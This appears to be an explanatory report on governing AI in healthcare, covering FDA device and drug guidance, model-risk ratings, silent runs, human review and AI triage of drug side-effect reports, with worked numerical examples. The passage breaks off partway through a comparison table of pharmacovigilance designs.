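# Governing AI in healthcare before and after launch: internal use versus use in clinical, regulatory and safety decisions

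## What counts as internal use, and what changes before and after launch

Hospitals, drug companies and health agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) for tasks ranging from filling staff rotas to warning nurses that a patient is getting worse. Governing AI in healthcare means deciding how much testing each tool needs before anyone relies on it, who checks its output, what records to keep and when to switch it off. According to *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026), nearly a third of US hospitals have already put generative AI, which writes text, into their electronic health records, and 72% of physicians report using healthcare AI at work.

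A clinic manager uses a language model to summarize the past month's records, including how many diabetic patients came in and how long their visits ran, and plans next month's nursing shifts from the result. A doctor at the same clinic has the model summarize one patient's record, reads the summary and writes a prescription. If the model leaves some visits out of the manager's summary, the clinic could be short of a nurse on a few afternoons, but if it leaves a penicillin allergy out of the doctor's summary, the patient could be given penicillin.

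The manager's use is internal, meaning the AI output only organizes or speeds up the organization's own work and has no effect on a clinical, regulatory or safety decision. The doctor's use is decision-relevant, meaning the output influences a decision about a patient's care, a regulator's requirement or the safety of a product. The clinic has to classify each use, because the software is the same in both cases and an inventory entry of "language model, approved" would record almost nothing useful.

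US device law works similarly. In 2016 Congress excluded several kinds of software from the legal definition of a medical device, including software intended for the administrative support of a health care facility, such as billing, appointment schedules and laboratory workflow. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices in the US, applies this exclusion to each software function separately, whatever platform it runs on (*Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies Resulting from Section 3060*, 2019). Within a single laboratory information system, storing and displaying test results therefore falls outside the definition, while a function that analyzes data from a device and flags a value as out of range falls inside it.

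The FDA's draft guidance for medicines, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), does not cover AI that companies use for "operational efficiencies", such as internal workflows, resource allocation and writing a regulatory submission. This exclusion applies only if the use does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. Using AI to draft a submission falls outside the guidance while the model only rewords results that people have already checked, but arguably falls within it once the model starts producing the results. The FDA assesses a model's "context of use", meaning its specific role and scope in answering a particular question.

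The device exclusion depends on intended use, meaning the purpose that a developer or organization states for a tool, but staff may use the tool for something else. If the clinic's doctors start reading the manager's summaries before appointments, the use becomes decision-relevant even though the software and its label haven't changed. The staffing plan can also harm patients if it leaves too few nurses on a ward, so a clinic that let the model set its rota without anyone checking it would have trouble calling that use purely administrative.

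### Two meanings of "triage"

In an emergency department, triage means judging how urgently a patient needs care, which is a clinical decision. Software makers also use the word for ordering a work queue so that staff first read the items most likely to be urgent. Ordering a queue can be internal work. If a team reads all 200 of the day's messages by noon, the order matters little. But if the team reads only 150, the ranking determines which 50 people wait until tomorrow. And if the software closes the lowest-ranked messages before anyone reads them, it has in effect decided that those people need nothing.

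Radiologists who use AI triage software usually read every scan it has flagged before any scan it has not, according to *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms* (2024), by the FDA researchers Thompson, Levine and colleagues. A scan showing a real emergency that the AI missed therefore waits behind all the false alarms. The researchers calculate that the software saves the most time in busy, short-staffed departments, which are presumably also where an unflagged scan waits longest.

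Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, simulated the chest X-ray queue of a university hospital in Hamburg over 11,000 days, about a million X-rays. When AI ordered the queue, the average wait for a report on a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) fell from 80.1 minutes to 35.6. The longest wait rose from 890 minutes to 1,178, nearly 20 hours, because the model missed some cases and sent them to the back. The researchers then added a rule that moved any X-ray to the front once it had waited too long. This cut the longest wait to 979 minutes and added only three minutes to the average. The simulation had one virtual radiologist and a queue that emptied every 24 hours, so the exact figures will not carry over to other hospitals, though the mechanism should.

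Large gains have also been reported in real deployments. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* cites one in which the median time to detect bleeding in the skull fell from 512 minutes to 19. A median can improve that much even if a few missed patients wait longer than before, so it doesn't show that every patient was diagnosed sooner.

The FDA regulates this kind of queue software as a medical device. Under the federal rule, which FindLaw reproduces, the software may not remove cases from the reading queue, and it runs alongside standard care, which remains the default for every case. These requirements address the risk of the software closing cases, but they address long waits less well. The rule's example of a performance measure is faster review of the prioritized images, and a developer could meet that measure even if the longest waits grew.

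### How much the output weighs, and how bad an error would be

When organizations and regulators classify a use of AI, they consider how much its output weighs in the decision relative to other evidence, and how serious the result would be if the decision were wrong. The FDA's 2025 draft guidance calls these factors model influence and decision consequence, and combines them into a rating of model risk. IntuitionLabs' *FDA Draft Guidance on AI in Drug Development Explained* (2026), a consultancy's summary, uses the same two factors as the basis for deciding how much validation a model needs.

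The weight a person gives the software's output is harder to judge, because their formal right to disagree with it reveals little about how much they rely on it. The clinic's manager can check the model's count against last year's rota and her own memory, but the doctor with ten minutes per patient may have only the summary. People also tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which researchers call automation bias. In the presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain that this bias grows when a decision is urgent, because the user has no time to consider anything else. They give the example of software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA does not intend to enforce its device requirements for that software, but it keeps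 oversight of the same function if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

### The controls

In its draft on medicines, the FDA recommends that oversight, test standards and documentation grow with the risk of the model in its context of use. The table below is one reasonable way to apply that idea to the clinic's two uses of one model, though no regulator prescribes it.

| Control | What it involves | Staffing plan | Summary before prescribing |
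|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch: classification | Write down the use and who acts on the output | One entry in the inventory | Full risk assessment |
| Before launch: local validation | Test on the organization's own patients, data and workflow | Compare one month with a manual count | Clinicians compare summaries with full records |
| Before launch: silent run | Run on live data and hide the output from staff | Usually unnecessary | Several weeks, with a count of errors |
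| Before launch: approval | Someone with authority accepts the remaining risk | The manager | A committee with clinical members |
| In use: human review | A qualified person checks the output | Manager looks over the totals | Doctor checks each summary against the record |
| After launch: monitoring | Measure performance again at intervals | Compare the plan with actual visits | Regular audit, broken down by patient group |
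| After launch: incident reporting | Staff record errors and near misses | Ordinary IT ticket | Patient-safety report |
| After launch: change control | Retest before a new version goes live | Quick recheck | Repeat the validation |
| After launch: withdrawal | Switch the tool off under conditions agreed in advance | Back to the spreadsheet | Back to the full record, the same day |

An AI use has to be classified first, and the classification has to be revisited if the use changes. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), which concerns language models that grade the output of other AI, proposes three tiers according to whether the output influences patient care. Research and teaching uses are in the lowest tier and need little beyond openness about the model's limits and compliance with data policies. Uses that may directly inform care are in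 the highest tier and need testing in real clinical settings. Under the proposal, institutions start with low-tier uses and move up only after meeting the requirements of each tier. The clinic whose doctors gradually began reading the manager's summaries moved up without meeting any of these requirements.

### Testing before launch

Local validation often uses two measures. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a tool flags, and positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true cases. The Hamburg figures illustrate both, using rounded counts calculated from the published rates. Of 1,000 chest X-rays at that hospital, about 38 show a pneumothorax. At the setting that gave the shortest average waits, the model flags 31 of the 38, a sensitivity of 82%. It also flags 48 X-rays that show no pneumothorax, so 31 of its 79 flags are true cases, a positive predictive value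 of 39%.

Catching more cases also means raising more false alarms. At a more sensitive setting, the model catches 36 of the 38 cases but raises 192 false alarms, and its positive predictive value (the share of flags that are correct) drops to 16%. In the simulation, the longest wait for a pneumothorax rose to 1,293 minutes at this setting, probably because the few missed cases now sat behind many more false alarms.

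Positive predictive value also depends on how common the condition is. With the first setting's error rates, the value falls to about 14% at a hospital where 1% of X-rays show a pneumothorax. A vendor's figure can be accurate where it was measured and still mislead elsewhere, which is the main reason to test locally. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI* reports that the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of clinicians and companies, advise health systems to ask vendors how they validated a tool and whether they can validate it on site.

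A silent run comes closer to real conditions because the tool works on live data, but the organization logs its output without showing it to staff. Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, did this with a model that predicts how long a patient will stay. Over six months in 2024, the model made a prediction at each of 1,052 admissions to the hospital's heart services, and the team later compared the stored predictions with the actual lengths of stay, according to *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*. Clinicians could not see the predictions, so the predictions could not affect how long patients stayed.

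According to Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, a silent run can establish accuracy, differences between patient groups and the likely number of alerts, but not whether care improves once people act on the output. For that they recommend a randomized comparison where feasible. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) concludes that a good silent run does not by itself justify going live. It proposes that approval also require acceptance criteria fixed in advance, named clinical and technical owners, a way to roll the tool back and a written account of the remaining risks. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of the research, found that terminology and reporting for silent runs vary widely and that there is no formal guidance, so two hospitals that each report a silent run may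 have done quite different things.

### Human review

Human review means that a named, qualified person checks an AI output and can change or reject it before anyone uses it. Organizations use the phrase for three arrangements of quite different strength. Sign-off is the only one in which a person approves every output before it is used, as when a doctor checks each summary against the record. Under sampling, a person checks some of the outputs, often after they have gone out, and nobody reads the rest. With a power to override, outputs take effect by default, but a person can step in.

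Poursoltan and colleagues call a use "human-in-the-loop" when a person decides what to do with the output, and "human-on-the-loop" when the tool acts first and staff review it later. They do not treat greater automation as the natural goal, and they expect many uses to keep a human in the loop permanently. Later review depends on the right cases reaching a person and on that person finding errors in time to correct them.

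The value of a sign-off depends on how carefully the reviewer read the draft. A doctor who accepts 95 of 100 AI drafts unchanged may have received 95 good drafts or may have stopped reading, and the log looks the same either way. Reviewers also make mistakes. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study of AI that extracted quality measures from hospital records, in which nearly half of the disagreements between the AI and human staff turned out to be human errors. They recommend that someone adjudicate disagreements before counting them for or against the tool. Experiments on AI-drafted replies to patients have begun to measure how often reviewers catch AI errors.

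The records an organization needs depend on how it reviews outputs. If reviewers sign off on outputs, tracing an error requires the output, the model version that produced it, the reviewer's name and any changes the reviewer made. If reviewers check only a sample, the organization also needs to know which outputs nobody checked.

### After launch

Patients, data and medical practice change, and a model's performance changes with them. This drift is the main reason to keep measuring performance. Measurement is difficult because a useful tool changes the outcomes it predicts. Suppose a model flags 100 patients as likely to fall, and 30 of them would fall if nobody acted. Nurses act, and 10 fall. The measured positive predictive value drops from 30% to 10%, and an analyst who didn't know the nurses had acted would conclude that the model had decayed. Poursoltan and colleagues warn about this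 effect. A falling score is a reason to investigate, and the investigators need to know what staff did with the alerts.

Incident reports catch problems that the statistics miss, such as a single dangerous summary in a month of good ones. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations*, voluntary reporting of AI safety events is one of the seven elements of the guidance from the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI. Change control covers new model versions, edits to the instructions that staff give a language model, and changes to the threshold at which a tool raises an alert, since any of these can undo an earlier validation. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* proposes that organizations decide in advance which triggers, such as repeated overrides or safety events, lead to recalibration, suspension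 or retirement. It is unclear whether organizations do this, because *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found frequent calls for such arrangements but little direct evidence of how anyone monitors, adapts and retires models in routine practice.

### Who sets the rules

Several bodies set rules for AI in healthcare, and their authority overlaps. Medical-device regulators decide whether software counts as a device and what its maker must prove. Drug regulators cover AI that produces evidence about medicines or is used to make them. Laws on AI itself, chiefly the European Union's AI Act, add duties that depend on the use. Accreditors look at the hospital as a whole. The Joint Commission now offers a voluntary certification in the responsible use of AI, which does not certify individual products, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for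 healthcare organizations*. The rest is left to the organization itself, and in the US that is a great deal. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) says it is unclear who in the US should set the rules, validate the models and pay when things go wrong, and that the Joint Commission's guidance leaves many of the details to healthcare organizations. For AI that plans staffing, for example, a clinic's own policy may be the only rule apart from privacy law.

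## The FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI in drug submissions

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce evidence about medicines. The agency's drug center had received more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023, according to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA official, told a conference that the total since 2016 had passed 800 by December 2025, and that most were for cancer drugs (Eglovitch, 2025, *Experts call on FDA to provide greater clarity on its approach*). Companies use AI to select trial participants, predict how the body will process a drug, replace some animal studies and choose manufacturing conditions.

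The draft is advisory. The FDA explains that "should" in its guidance means a recommendation, and that a company may take a different approach that satisfies the law. Companies still study guidance closely because it indicates what the agency's reviewers are likely to ask for.

### The scope rule

The draft guidance excludes two kinds of AI use. The first is drug discovery, the early search for promising molecules, presumably because a molecule that AI suggests still has to pass the usual animal and human studies. The second is use for "operational efficiencies", but only for uses "that do not impact patient safety, drug quality, or the reliability of results" from a study.

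Whether the guidance covers these uses depends on that proviso, because internal workflows, resource allocation and drafting can each meet or fail it. Suppose a company runs a trial at 80 hospitals and uses a model to plan its staff's travel. If the model only picks the dates, a bad plan wastes some money on train tickets. If it also picks the ten hospitals where staff will compare the trial data with patients' charts, errors at the other 70 may go uncorrected and end up in the results. Both uses are resource allocation, but only the first is clearly outside the guidance.

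In a footnote, the FDA defines "regulatory decision-making" broadly, to include both its own decisions and the actions companies take to comply with its rules, such as those on manufacturing, trials of unapproved drugs and safety duties after a drug goes on sale. A camera system that checks vials on a production line can therefore be within scope even though nobody at the FDA sees the result of each check.

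### The seven steps

For uses within scope, the FDA proposes a method for establishing a model's "credibility", meaning trust in its performance in a particular context of use, based on evidence. A model that is credible for one question may not be credible for the next. The FDA took the main concepts from an engineering standard that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers wrote for physics-based models of medical devices. The method has seven steps:

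1. State the question of interest, meaning the specific question, decision or concern that the model addresses.
2. Define the context of use: what the model does, how people will use its output, and what other evidence will help to answer the question.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Write a plan for showing that the output is credible in that context.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
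7. Decide whether the model is good enough for that context of use.

The FDA defines model risk as the possibility that a model's output leads to a wrong decision and so to harm, which makes it a property of the use and not of the software. Model risk combines model influence (the weight of the AI evidence relative to the other evidence) and decision consequence (how serious a wrong answer would be). The FDA recommends considering both the severity and the probability of harm when rating decision consequence. The company rates each factor independently, then combines them in a matrix in which model risk rises with either factor.

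The ratings require judgment, and the FDA expects the company to discuss them with agency staff. The guidance illustrates the first three steps with two hypothetical drugs.

**Drug A** can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose, though some proved to be at low risk. For a new trial, the company wants to use a model to predict each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values, so that low-risk participants can go home. The question of interest is which participants can safely do without hospital monitoring. The model's influence is high because the decision would rest on its prediction alone. The consequence is also high, because a participant wrongly sent home could have the reaction far from treatment. The FDA therefore rates the model risk as high.

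**Drug B** is an injectable medicine that comes in vials holding several doses. The manufacturer wants to use AI to detect wrong fill volumes from images of every vial. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, for example if a nurse cannot draw up the labeled amount, so the consequence is high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a representative sample from each batch before release. Because of this independent check, the FDA rates the model's influence as low and the model risk as medium.

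Sampling catches widespread errors more reliably than rare ones. Suppose a batch has 10,000 vials and the manufacturer measures 50. If a faulty pump underfills a tenth of the batch, the sample will almost certainly include at least one bad vial. If only 20 vials are underfilled, the chance that the sample includes one of them is about 10%, and the AI is in practice the only check on the unsampled vials. The FDA's low rating is easier to defend if the question in step 1 is whether the batch as a whole was filled properly than if it is whether each vial was. The wording of that question can therefore affect the rating in step 3.

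### Drug A with a clinician

If a clinician instead decides who goes home, using the model's prediction together with other evidence, the model influence rating can fall but the decision consequence rating stays high. The FDA tells companies to rate consequence without regard to how they use the model, and a participant who has the reaction at home is in the same danger whoever made the decision.

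| Case | Who or what decides | Decision consequence | Model influence | Model risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A, the FDA's example | The model alone | High | High | High |
| Drug A, with a clinician (a variation on the FDA's example) | A clinician, using the model and other evidence | High | Lower, if the other evidence is independent | Medium at best |
| Drug B, the FDA's example | The model, plus measurements on a sample from each batch | High | Low | Medium |

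Drug B's model is rated medium risk because it combines high consequence with low influence. By the same reasoning, clinical review could lower Drug A's model to medium risk at best, because the reaction can be fatal and the consequence therefore stays high.

The clinician's review also has to catch some of the model's errors to reduce the risk. Suppose the trial has 1,000 participants, 40 of whom would have the reaction, and the model puts four of those 40 in the low-risk group. If the clinician examines each low-risk participant, asks about past reactions and keeps two of the four in hospital, the review halves the number of dangerous discharges. If the clinician sees only the words "low risk" and approves every discharge, all four go home, as they would have without the review. A clinician who looks at the same laboratory values as the model falls between these two cases, because the same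 missing information may mislead both. The check for Drug B is stronger because measuring the liquid in a vial doesn't depend on the camera.

The company could also limit which of the model's ratings clinicians can override. If they can keep a participant the model rates low-risk in hospital but can't send a high-risk one home, their review can only reduce the number of dangerous discharges. If they can do both, they might also send home someone the model had correctly flagged. The FDA's example doesn't address this, but a company would have to decide it before it could say how much influence the model has.

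When a person is part of the process, the FDA recommends that companies evaluate the human and the AI together, not just the model alone. For Drug A, a company could give clinicians past participants' records and the model's predictions, then count the participants who had the reaction but whom the clinicians would have sent home. This test would expose a reviewer who approves every prediction. Without it, a company has an incentive to add a clinician in name only and claim the lower rating, which means less work in the later steps.

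### How the work grows with the risk

In Step 4, the longest part of the draft, the FDA says a company should describe the model's inputs, outputs and design, the data used to build it, the training method and the evaluation. The agency may ask for only minimal information in these categories for some low-risk models, but for everything on the list and more for high-risk models. High-risk models should also meet stricter criteria, which the company should describe in more detail. The FDA does not set a passing threshold for any risk rating, so a company has to propose its own, such as how many missed reactions would be too many for Drug A, and discuss it with the agency.

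Some of the items that look like paperwork matter a great deal for a model like Drug A's. One is the loss function, the formula that scores the model's errors during training. If it penalizes a needless night in hospital as heavily as a missed reaction, the model may learn to send too many people home. Another is the source of the test data, which should be independent of the data used to build the model, for example from a different trial. If the same participants appear in both, the model may do well simply because their data were used to build it.

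The FDA also asks for confidence intervals on every performance estimate. If Drug A's model is tested on 30 past participants who had the reaction and catches all 30, its measured sensitivity is 100%, but with so few cases the data are still compatible with a model that misses almost one in ten. For a rare reaction, a company may not have enough cases to show that its model is safe to use alone, however good the model is.

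In step 6 the company writes up its results in a credibility assessment report. The company may have to include the report in a submission, or it may keep the report and show it to the FDA on request, for example during an inspection. The FDA recommends settling this in early discussions. It notes that companies generally keep their procedures for monitoring side effects of marketed drugs in-house and show them on request.

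If the report shows that the model isn't credible enough for its risk, the FDA lists five possible responses in step 7. The company can:

- add other kinds of evidence, which lowers the model's influence;
- test more rigorously or add development data;
- put controls in place to reduce the risk;
- change the modeling approach;
- reject or revise the context of use.

Adding a clinician to Drug A's process is an example of the first response. The company could also narrow the context of use, for instance by letting the model send home only participants under 40 with normal liver tests, if the evidence for that group is strong.

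### After the model is in use

Many AI analyses in drug submissions run once on a fixed set of data and don't need monitoring afterwards. But a model in a factory may run for years while suppliers, equipment and lighting change, and some models keep adapting on their own. For these models, the FDA recommends life cycle maintenance, meaning planned monitoring and control of changes so that the model stays fit for its context of use. The plan should set out the performance measures, how often to check them and what would trigger a retest. The frequency and level of detail should depend on the risk.

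For Drug B, switching to a supplier whose glass is slightly darker could change the images enough to affect the model's readings. The manufacturer's change-control system should catch this before the new vials reach the line. Depending on how much the model's performance changes, the company may have to repeat parts of the credibility plan, retrain the model or report the change to the FDA. Companies can also propose in their marketing application how they will manage future changes, and agree with the FDA in advance which ones they can make without a submission first. This would help a manufacturer that expects to retrain its model every few months.

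Drug A would be harder to monitor. In the earlier trials everyone stayed in hospital, so the company has complete records of who had the reaction. In the new trial, participants sent home on the model's prediction would be observed less closely, although they are the people the company most needs data on. A mild reaction at home might go unrecorded, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. The company could reduce this problem by keeping a few randomly chosen low-risk participants in hospital and comparing their outcomes with the predictions, though they would occupy some of the beds the model was meant to free.

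### A submission that misstates a result

The FDA lists drafting a submission as an example of a use that the draft guidance doesn't cover. Suppose a company has a language model draft the safety summary for a new drug. In the trial, 12 of the 200 participants who took the drug had serious liver injuries, but the model writes "2 of 200" and nobody at the company notices.

The more convincing reading is that the guidance applies to this use, at least for this draft, because the proviso also covers patient safety. An FDA reviewer who relied on the summary might approve the drug without a warning about the liver. The argument for the other reading is that the trial data are intact, the study's results are as reliable as before, and the model only wrote text.

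A company has to classify a use before it knows whether the model will make such an error. The FDA excludes uses that "do not impact" safety but doesn't say whether a possible effect is enough to bring a use within scope. If it is, almost any tool that drafts text about clinical results would be in scope, and the exclusion for drafting would apply to little more than cover letters. If only an actual effect counts, companies wouldn't find out that the guidance applied to them until after the harm was done.

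A sensible approach is to consider how the draft is checked before submission. If a qualified person compares every number with the study's tables, they will correct the "2" to "12" before it affects a decision, and the company can reasonably treat the drafting as internal. Omissions are harder to catch than wrong numbers, because a summary that leaves out the liver injuries may contain no false figure. The reviewer would have to go through a list of the study's main findings and check that each one appears in the text.

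Eglovitch reported that Fakhouri, whom the FDA named as a contact on the draft before she left the agency, said at the December 2025 conference that writing regulatory documents is out of scope. That fits the list of examples but doesn't settle how the scope rule applies to a draft that gets a result wrong. The company with the wrong liver figure would have a serious problem under either reading of the rule, because a use outside the guidance is still subject to the law. False AI-generated data that a company sends to the FDA without independent checking may count as a material misrepresentation whatever the company intended, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Artificial Intelligence In Life Sciences* (2026). The FDA has also cited a manufacturer for failing to review AI-written factory documents, as the National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against "Over-Reliance" on AI Pharmaceutical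 Manufacturing* (2026) describes.

### Complaints about the scope, and the advice to ask early

Drug companies broadly supported the approach but wanted clearer boundaries. PhRMA, which represents large drugmakers, urged the FDA to explicitly exclude AI models that do not influence patient safety, according to The Pharma Letter's *Drugmakers call for clarity as FDA reviews AI use in drug development*. Some commenters thought key elements were too vague to work in practice. RAPS, the professional society for regulatory affairs, reported that the biotechnology group BIO supported the exclusion for operational efficiencies and asked how the guidance fits with existing rules for clinical trials and manufacturing. In *10 practical takeaways from FDA's biopharma AI guidance* (2025), the law firm Covington also found that the draft leaves some points open.

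PhRMA's request might not settle much, because the draft already excludes operational uses with no effect on safety, quality or study results, and companies would still have to decide which uses those are. BIO's question is more useful because it concerns the cases where the uncertainty is greatest. Fakhouri called these cases "gray areas", where a company uses AI in running a trial or making a drug and the AI may never appear in a submission, but an FDA inspector can still examine it. She said industry would benefit from more guidance there.

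In the draft guidance, the FDA encourages companies to contact it early if they are unsure whether a use is within scope, and it lists programs they can approach, including separate ones for trial design and manufacturing. This is good advice for the maker of Drug A, which has a specific product, trial and serious risk to discuss. It is less practical for a company with 200 small AI tools across its trial operations, which can't realistically ask the FDA about each one. Private answers also don't help other companies with the same question unless the FDA publishes them.

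Leadership changes at the agency may make asking harder. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, and its chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh, have both left. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) quotes Fakhouri as saying that the leadership of the agency's AI efforts is now unclear. The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, said that AI remains a top priority.

### Whether the guidance is final

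The guidance still appears to be a draft as of December 2026. The FDA's page labeled it "Draft" and "Not for implementation" in June 2026, and the US health department's guidance portal still listed it as a draft in late July. The FDA does not seem to have announced a final version by late November. The *CDER Guidance Agenda* (2026), the FDA drug center's list of planned documents, is little help in predicting a final version because it covers new drafts and revisions of earlier guidance.

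Under an executive order of September 2026, the FDA now uses "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in new public documents. According to the FDA (2026), the order creates no new requirements for companies, and existing guidance documents stay as written until their next substantive revision. A final version of this guidance would therefore probably have a different title, but the new term alone wouldn't mean that the rules had changed.

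### The FDA-EMA principles

In January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the European Union, issued ten joint principles for using AI in drug development. Going by the headings in EIN Presswire's *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development*, developers should design around people, match their effort to the risk, follow established standards, state the context of use clearly and bring in experts from several fields. They should also document and manage their data, build the model by sound methods, test its performance in ways that fit the risk, manage it over its whole life and present essential information clearly.

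Several of these match the 2025 draft closely, including context of use, risk-based assessment and life cycle management. Their main addition is that European regulators also agree. A company that plans to sell Drug A in both markets can expect regulators on both sides to ask about the AI's context of use, so it has more reason to write one good description early. The headings on human-centric design and multidisciplinary expertise emphasize people more than the seven steps do, although the FDA already asks companies to test the human and the AI together.

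The principles are not binding. The FDA says industry "can consider" them. Crowell & Moring call the data requirements in two of them "mandatory prerequisites", but the FDA's description of its own document is more reliable. Existing rules do separately require accurate and traceable data in submissions. None of the ten headings covers which uses are in scope, so the principles probably won't help a company decide whether its drafting tool counts as internal.

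The FDA's drug center may issue more specific guidance. In 2026 it added to its agenda a document on software assurance (the checks that show software works as intended) for AI systems in drug manufacturing and clinical investigations, according to RAPS's *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*. Fakhouri called these two areas gray. The FDA notes that it is not bound to issue everything on the agenda.

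## Sorting reports of drug side effects

After a medicine goes on sale, its maker has to collect reports of harm from patients, doctors, medical journals and studies, assess them, and pass them to regulators. Much of this work, which companies call pharmacovigilance, looks clerical, but if someone files a report wrongly, the regulator may get it late or never. The FDA's 2025 draft guidance lists processing these reports among the uses of AI that can support regulatory decisions.

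### The path of a report

Suppose a nurse phones a company to say that a 70-year-old man taking its blood thinner is in hospital with a bleeding ulcer. A staff member records the call and checks that it includes a patient, a reporter, a medicine and an event, the minimum for a valid report. The company looks for duplicates, because the man's doctor may have reported the same bleed. Someone then codes the description using a standard medical dictionary, so the company can count "threw up" and "vomiting" together.

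Next, the company assesses the event's seriousness, expectedness and causality. An event is serious if, for example, it kills the patient, threatens their life, puts them in hospital or leaves a lasting disability. It is expected if the drug's label already lists it. To judge whether the drug caused the event, the company considers factors such as the timing of the doses and the patient's other illnesses.

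These judgments determine the deadline. Under US regulations (21 CFR 314.80), a company must report a serious and unexpected reaction to the FDA within 15 calendar days of first receiving the information. Other reports go in periodic batches, every three months for the first three years after approval and then once a year. Under EU law (Article 107 of Directive 2001/83/EC), the limit is 15 days for every serious suspected reaction, expected or not, and 90 days for non-serious ones that occur in the EU. The man's ulcer is therefore a 15-day report in the EU. In the US it can wait for the next periodic batch, because the labels of blood thinners already warn of bleeding. In clinical trials, the US and the EU allow only seven days for unexpected reactions that are fatal or life-threatening.

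If a nurse or patient sends in a report unprompted, the company has to pass it on by the deadline even if it doubts that the drug was to blame. The company's view of the cause matters more for reports from studies, and later, when it looks for patterns across many reports.

### Where companies use AI

*Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), from the Geneva-based Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), describes uses of AI at almost every step of this path. The working group behind it included regulators, drug companies and academics. The report sets out principles and has no legal force. The final version came out on 4 December 2025, according to CIOMS's web page *Working Group XIV*.

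The table below lists the steps and marks which uses are internal.

| Step | What AI can do | Is this internal use? |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Find possible cases in journals, social media and free text | No, if it discards anything |
| Translation and data entry | Translate the report and fill in the form | No, because later steps rely on the result |
| Duplicate check | Find pairs of reports that may describe the same event | Yes, if a person confirms each match |
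| Coding | Suggest standard terms | No, because regulators receive the codes |
| Queue order | Put the reports that look urgent first | Yes, if staff read every report in time |
| Seriousness and expectedness | Propose a classification | No, because the classification sets the deadline |
| Causality | Estimate whether the drug was responsible | No |
| Submission | Copy approved data between systems | Yes, if the content stays the same |

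Duplicate checking is one of the oldest of these uses. Some organizations have relied on AI for it since at least the 2010s, and the databases of the World Health Organization, the FDA and the EU all use machine learning or statistical matching to find duplicates. The task is hard because very few of the possible pairs of reports are duplicates. CIOMS calculates that if 10% of the reports in a database of a million have one duplicate, the chance that two randomly chosen reports are duplicates is 1 in 10 million.

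CIOMS notes that a missed duplicate does little harm to patients. Merging reports that aren't duplicates can be worse. If software merges the reports of two different men with bleeding ulcers, for example, one case disappears from the count. CIOMS accepts that an organization may flag possible duplicates broadly when a person reviews each pair, but says it should be more conservative when software removes duplicates automatically.

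There is little public evidence about companies' own tools. CIOMS found that much of the research on AI for pharmacovigilance is still experimental, and that companies may be relying largely on vendors' software that nobody has described publicly. Most of the published examples of routine use it cites come from regulators and international databases, including the Swedish medicines agency's automated triage of incoming reports.

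### One tool, three designs

A hypothetical company receives 10,000 reports, 500 of which need urgent reporting. Its tool has a sensitivity of 96%, so it flags 480 of the 500. Its specificity, the share of other reports it correctly leaves unflagged, is 80%.

| | Urgent | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 480 | 1,900 | 2,380 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 7,600 | 7,620 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

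About one in five flagged reports is urgent, compared with one in 381 unflagged reports. What happens to the 20 urgent reports that went unflagged depends on how the company uses the tool.

**AI orders the queue and people read everything.** Suppose all 10,000 reports arrive on a Monday and staff start that day, reading 500 per working day. By the end of the 15-day limit they have read 6,000. If they read in random order, about 200 of the 500 urgent reports are late. If they read the flagged reports first, they get to all 480 of the flagged urgent reports within a week, and only about 10 of the 20 urgent reports that the AI missed are late. If they read 1,000 a day, they finish all 10,000 by the second Friday, which leaves a few days to assess and submit the last cases.

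As long as staff read every report, the tool helps a great deal here and its errors only cause delay. If the company sees the tool working well and halves the team, the unflagged reports could wait for months, and the company would in practice have moved to the next design without deciding to.

**AI closes the unflagged reports unread.** This saves 7,620 readings, or 76% of the work, but nobody reads the 20 missed reports. The company must still send closed reports to regulators, in periodic batches for non-urgent reports in the US and within 90 days for non-serious ones in the EU. Even if it sends them automatically, the 20 missed reports arrive with the wrong label and probably after their deadline.

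The harm depends on which 20 reports these are. If they are scattered across 200 long-established drugs, the company has broken 20 deadlines, but regulators have probably lost little knowledge about any one drug. If all 20 describe liver failure in people taking the same new drug, the company may have closed the first evidence of a serious danger. Sensitivity is 96% in both cases, which is a good reason to follow CIOMS's recommendation to look at individual errors and performance in subgroups as well as the overall score.

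**AI drafts the assessment and a person signs it.** Suppose the model wrongly drafts "not serious" for the same 20 reports. The person signing can correct the drafts by checking the original reports, which show that the patients went to hospital. The drafts leave this out, so someone who reads only the drafts would approve the wrong assessments.

| Design | Reports a person reads | The 20 missed reports | Main weakness |
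|---|---|---|---|
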